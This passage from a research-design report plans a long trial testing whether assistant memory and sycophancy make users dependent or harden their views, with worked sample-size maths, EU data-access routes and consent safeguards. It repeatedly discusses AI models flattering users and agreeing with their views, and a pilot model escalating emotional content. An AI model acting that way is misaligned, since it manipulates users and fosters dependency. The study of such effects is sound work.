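Of the two trials that randomly assigned memory, one lasted five days and the other four weeks. The experiments on flattery and political certainty did not vary memory. A study that could settle the dispute would have to vary both memory and flattery, last for months and follow people as they use an assistant in ordinary life.

### State the comparison

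To make the question "Does personalisation make people dependent?" specific enough to test, a study can compare people with memory switched on and people with memory switched off after six months with the same assistant. Both groups need the same model, with updates on the same day.

They also need the same instructions, since a difference in instructions may explain why Akbulut and colleagues found the memory group less willing to take advice on the first day of their five-day trial. One way to avoid this problem is to replace the memory with a placebo, text that contains nothing about the user. In an audit, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the profile of an invented person chosen to be as unlike the user as possible. Real people in a six-month study would soon notice that the assistant's responses were tailored to someone else, so impersonal text of the same length would be safer.

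The plan also has to say whether participants are new or long-term users. On X, switching the feed algorithm on changed people's views but switching it off did not, probably because users had already followed new accounts. Similarly, turning off memory for someone with two years of history tests the effect of losing it, while giving memory to a new user tests what it adds. A trial could include both groups but should analyse them separately.

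### Cross memory with sycophancy

Memory makes some models more agreeable, so a simple comparison of memory on and off cannot show whether stored information or flattery caused a change. Akbulut's team left this question to future research. A factorial design, which combines every setting of one factor with every setting of another, can answer it:

| | Reduced sycophancy | Ordinary sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
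| Memory off | A | C |
| Memory on | B | D |

A fifth group, N, gets no assistant. Comparing an ordinary product with a less flattering one is easier to justify than making an assistant more sycophantic for half a year. If each letter stands for that group's average score, then:

effect of memory = [(B − A) + (D − C)] / 2

effect of sycophancy = [(C − A) + (D − B)] / 2

interaction = (D − C) − (B − A)

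effect of using an assistant at all = A − N

Suppose that the average scores on a dependency scale are 2.0 with no assistant, 2.4 in groups A and B, 2.6 in C and 3.0 in D. Memory then adds 0.4 points with ordinary sycophancy and nothing with reduced sycophancy, an interaction of 0.4 points. Researchers who tested only the ordinary product would conclude that memory was the problem. In this example, though, memory does harm only when sycophancy is at its ordinary level, so a developer could keep the memory and reduce the sycophancy.

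This reasoning works only if the reduced setting stays reduced when memory is on. Researchers would have to check this by scoring samples of replies from all four groups. They could also give participants a questionnaire such as *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026). In its validation experiment, people easily told highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones (d = 2.32), though differences between versions of a real product would be subtler.

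A short experiment can easily include a group without an assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann sent one group straight to their final decision, while the others talked to an ordinary or a more sycophantic chatbot for up to four minutes. In a six-month study, people assigned to go without an assistant could use one from elsewhere. Researchers could recruit people who rarely use assistants, promise them free access afterwards, and ask them every month what they have used. This group should also answer the same surveys as the others, because answering the same questions repeatedly can change people's answers.

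People whose assistant has memory may use it more, and heavier use may be how memory creates dependency. If so, comparing only people with equal hours of use would remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

### Choose outcomes before seeing data

Researchers should name one main outcome for each claim in advance, to limit chance findings.

The study would count people as dependent only if they report, in two surveys three months apart, that they have lost control of their use and that it disrupts their daily life. A high attachment score alone is not enough. A planned two-week pause at the end could test how people cope without the assistant. For example, the woman with the café plan might decide about the lease alone or ring her sister, or she might be unable to decide anything until the assistant came back. The surveys would also have to record benefits, such as better decisions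 or less loneliness.

For opinion reinforcement, the score has to follow each person's own starting view:

reinforcement = s × (final position − first position)

Here s is +1 for someone who started above the midpoint of the scale and −1 for someone who started below it. A positive score means that the person moved further in the direction they already leaned. People who give an extreme answer in one survey tend to give a milder one in the next, whatever happens in between. The average score may therefore be negative in every group, and only the difference between groups is informative. The score doesn't measure how certain people are of their opinions, so the survey needs a separate question about that.

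### How many people the study needs

The smallest difference that would matter determines the size of the study. For a comparison of two equal groups, a common rule is:

people per group ≈ 16 / d²

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, rounded up. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size d.

| Smallest effect that matters (d) | People per group | Margin of error around the estimate |
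|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 180 | ± 0.21 SD |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | ± 0.07 SD |
| 0.034 | about 14,000 | ± 0.02 SD |

The last row shows the size of the shift that eight weeks of stealth persuasion produced in Velez and colleagues' experiment. Detecting an effect a third as large takes nine times as many people. The margin of error matters most when a trial finds no effect, because a trial with 180 people per group cannot rule out an effect of 0.2.

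Real trials need more people than the rule suggests. Akbulut's team wanted a 90% chance of detecting d = 0.3, which raises the 16 in the rule to about 21 and the group size to 233. They planned for 380, presumably because they also corrected for testing several outcomes. Trials also have to allow for dropout. Nearly 10% of those who began the five-day trial did not finish it, and Kirk's team lost about a tenth of their participants in four weeks. If a six-month study lost a tenth of its remaining participants each month, 53% would be left at the end, so ending with a group of 1,600 would require about 3,000 recruits. Measuring everyone at the start can reduce the number needed, by about half if people's first and last scores have a correlation of 0.7.

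Detecting an interaction takes more people than detecting a memory effect of the same size. To detect a memory effect of 0.1, the factorial design needs 1,600 people with memory and 1,600 without, or 800 in each of the four groups. An interaction is a difference between two differences, each with its own error, so detecting one of 0.1 takes four times as many people, or 3,200 in each group. An interaction half that size would take 12,800 in each group. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* had about 290 participants, which was more than enough to detect the difference between the two types of chatbot, but it remained unclear whether that difference depended on the subject of the conversation. The researchers found such an interaction for only one part of the scale.

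The study would need 16,000 people to finish, 3,200 in each of the five groups. Paying each of them for six half-hour surveys, at the $20 an hour that Akbulut's team offered, would cost about $1 million.

Studies also need large samples to detect rare harms. If memory raised the share of people with serious dependency from 1% to 1.5%, a study would need about 7,700 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

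A larger sample does not help if the average conceals the harm. Suppose that memory makes 5% of users lonelier by a full standard deviation and 10% less lonely by half of one:

0.05 × 1 − 0.10 × 0.5 = 0

Recruiting more people would not change the average, which can hide differences between them. Li and colleagues, who want safety tests to cover whole histories of use, cite a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary wellbeing for some, worse for others and no difference for the rest. They also warn that badly designed subgroup analysis gives unreliable results. To guard against both problems, researchers can decide before the study what threshold counts as harm and which few vulnerable groups to examine, such as people who are already very lonely. They can then recruit extra people from those groups and count how many participants cross the threshold.

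### Five ways to collect the evidence

| Design | Main strength | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Paid trial | Researchers control memory, sycophancy and outcomes | Dropout, artificial topics, and use that ends when the pay does |
| Random encouragement to change the memory setting | People keep using their own accounts | Few people respond, and some switch back |
| Company rollout with a held-back group | Very large numbers and ordinary use | The company chooses what to measure and when to stop |
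| Donated chat logs | Years of real conversations | Volunteers are unusual, and nobody assigned their settings at random |
| Audit | Cheap, fast and precise about cause | Measures answers, not people |

Researchers should first audit whether a memory feature changes the assistant's answers, because a long trial would be wasted on one that hardly does. Hagar built the program TRACE for such audits. It splits memory into four stages that researchers can vary separately: what the records contain, which records the system selects, how it words them and how they reach the model. TRACE can also run the conditions in random order, so that changes a provider makes to the model during the audit are not mistaken for an effect of memory. But Hagar notes that commercial products rarely give researchers this much control.

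Wang and colleagues avoided that limit by testing customers' own accounts, but they used only 13 questions because people in pilot tests gave up on longer lists. Simulated users could get through a longer list, but they don't reliably show how flattery affects people.

Paid trials give researchers the most control but are the least realistic. Akbulut's team assigned a topic every day and told the model to keep to it, whereas people outside a trial choose their own topics. In a longer study, researchers could pay participants only for completing surveys and let them use the assistant as they liked.

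An encouragement design suits products that people already use. Researchers send a randomly chosen half of a group of users instructions for switching memory off, perhaps with a small payment. They then compare everyone who received the message with everyone who did not, whatever setting each person chose. Comparing people by their actual settings would be misleading, because those who turn memory off on their own may be more cautious about technology in general.

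Suppose that 60% of the people who got no message have memory on, compared with 30% of those who did, and that the no-message group scores 0.03 SD higher on dependency. Then:

effect of memory = 0.03 / (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.1 SD

The estimate applies only to people who changed their setting because of the message, and it assumes that the message had no other effect. A message about privacy could make people warier of the assistant even if they left memory on. The study also needs about 18,000 people per group instead of 1,600, because it has to detect a difference of 0.03.

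Companies can run much larger studies, since they often release features gradually anyway. A company that gave a new kind of memory to 99% of a billion users and held it back from a random 1% would have ten million people for comparison. If only one in a hundred of them answered a survey, the company would still have 100,000 responses. Because the other group is far larger, the held-back group needs only half as many people as the usual rule requires, or about 7,000 for d = 0.034.

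A company might look mainly at clicks, ratings and renewals, which rise whether people are satisfied or dependent, and might end the comparison as soon as the feature proves popular. Independent researchers would need to agree on the outcomes and the end date beforehand, and to receive a full record of other changes to the product. The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures in 2020 shows why these safeguards are needed.

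Donated logs are most useful when added to one of the other designs. The records that Dash and colleagues collected showed what ChatGPT had stored but not how it had affected users. Li and colleagues point out that a log omits how the user interpreted the replies, who else gave advice and what was happening in the user's life. But logs from participants in a randomised trial can help explain a difference in the survey results.

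### Getting data from the companies

Researchers who rely on a company's goodwill can lose access to its data at any time. X withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

The European Union's Digital Services Act offers researchers a legal route to ChatGPT's internal data. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations, which include assessing risks to elections and users' mental wellbeing. Article 40 then lets approved researchers request internal data to study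 such risks.

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe the procedure. Applicants must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A national regulator has 80 working days to send the company a formal request or explain why it will not, though it can extend the deadline. An application made in early January 2027 might lead to a request around the end of April. The company can ask for changes, but it cannot refuse on commercial grounds alone. Researchers may have to work inside a secure system without taking copies.

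It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, while many conversations involve no search. It argues that the ordinary chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If regulators disagree, researchers might get data on how memory affects search answers but not on how it affects conversations without search, such as one about a divorce.

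The most valuable data would be the results of experiments that OpenAI has already run. According to Tech Policy Press' *Reading the European Commission’s Proposed Implementation of DSA Article 40*, a draft of the detailed rules for Article 40 said researchers could request data used to personalise recommendations and the results of tests on new features. But a company can object that the data do not exist, so researchers could not use Article 40 to obtain a six-month comparison that nobody had carried out.

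The route has also been slow in practice. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes significant legal, technical and organisational barriers. In September 2026, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said that regulators had not yet approved any application for internal data, according to Bruns's summary of her talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Applicants have to prepare a data protection assessment and apply separately for each platform, although they don't need to be based in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this kind of access to investigate Google's AI summaries, but AlgorithmWatch's announcement describes only a request for access.

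For now, the dependable way to get records is through users, who can request their own and pass them on, as the participants in Dash's study did.

### Consent, privacy and stopping early

Researchers should tell participants, before they consent, that versions of the assistant may differ in what they remember and how readily they agree with users. A clause in a product's terms of service would not be enough for a study of dependency. Researchers cannot completely hide the memory setting, because people notice whether an assistant remembers them, but they don't have to reveal which result they expect.

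The five-day trial used some safeguards that a new study could copy. An ethics board at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, approved it. Afterwards the researchers told all participants, including those who had dropped out, which version they had used, and offered to delete their survey answers and conversations. The researchers had also read the conversations from a two-day pilot with 119 people, seen that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content, and changed the model's instructions before the main trial.

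Chat logs also contain private information about other people. The woman with the café plan can consent to share her conversations, but her sister has not agreed to let researchers read about their quarrel. Software on the participant's own device could remove names and send only counts or scores, though this would lose detail. Li and colleagues recommend collecting as little as possible and keeping it for a limited time, since a safety study that builds psychological profiles itself creates a privacy risk.

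Researchers also need to decide in advance when to stop. If a participant shows signs of a crisis, they should bring in a trained person and offer the participant the chance to leave the study without losing pay. An independent committee could also check each group's results every few weeks and stop testing any version that was clearly doing harm. But repeated checks make false alarms more likely. A committee that checks five times, using the usual 5% threshold each time, has about a 14% chance of finding a "significant" difference when none exists. The usual solution is to require stronger evidence at the early checks.

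Ending the study also carries risks, because some users of Replika and ChatGPT reacted badly when those products changed. Participants should know the closing date from the start and be able to keep a copy of what the assistant has stored. The two-week pause should be optional, and researchers should not offer it to people who seem to be at risk.

### What each result would mean

In the table, a "worse" outcome means that more people become dependent or that existing views harden more. A trial of assistants cannot show what social media feeds do, so the last column covers only how closely the result would match the findings on social media.

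| Result after six months | Dependency claim | Reinforcement claim | Comparison with social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory makes the outcome worse at both levels of sycophancy | Supported: personalisation contributes without extra flattery | Supported, if answers also leaned towards users' views | Poor match on opinions: Facebook's feed experiments found no such effect |
| Memory makes it worse only with ordinary sycophancy | Supported for products that flatter | Supported for products that flatter | Suggests a cause in training on approval, not in the selection of posts |
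| Sycophancy makes it worse, but memory does not | Flattery is to blame, not personalisation | Flattery is to blame, not personalisation | The filter bubble is the wrong comparison |
| All four assistant groups do equally worse than the group without one | An exposure effect, which switching off memory would not prevent | Use of the assistant hardens views, but tailoring does not | Closer to worries about time spent than to filter bubbles |
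| Memory increases use and attachment, but wellbeing holds up and people cope with the pause | Attachment or reliance, not dependency | No bearing | Resembles X's ranked feed, which raised engagement without a detectable effect on wellbeing |
| Averages stay the same, but memory pushes more people past the threshold of harm | Supported for a minority | Supported for a minority | A reason to re-examine feed experiments that reported mainly averages |
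| Users' views move towards the model's usual answer | No bearing | Contradicted for most users, unless they also become more certain of their original views | The opposite of a filter bubble |
| No difference, and the margin of error excludes any effect that matters | Contradicted for effects of that size within six months | Contradicted for effects of that size within six months | Slower effects remain possible, as they do for feeds |
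| No difference, but the margin of error is wide | Unsettled | Unsettled | Nothing follows |
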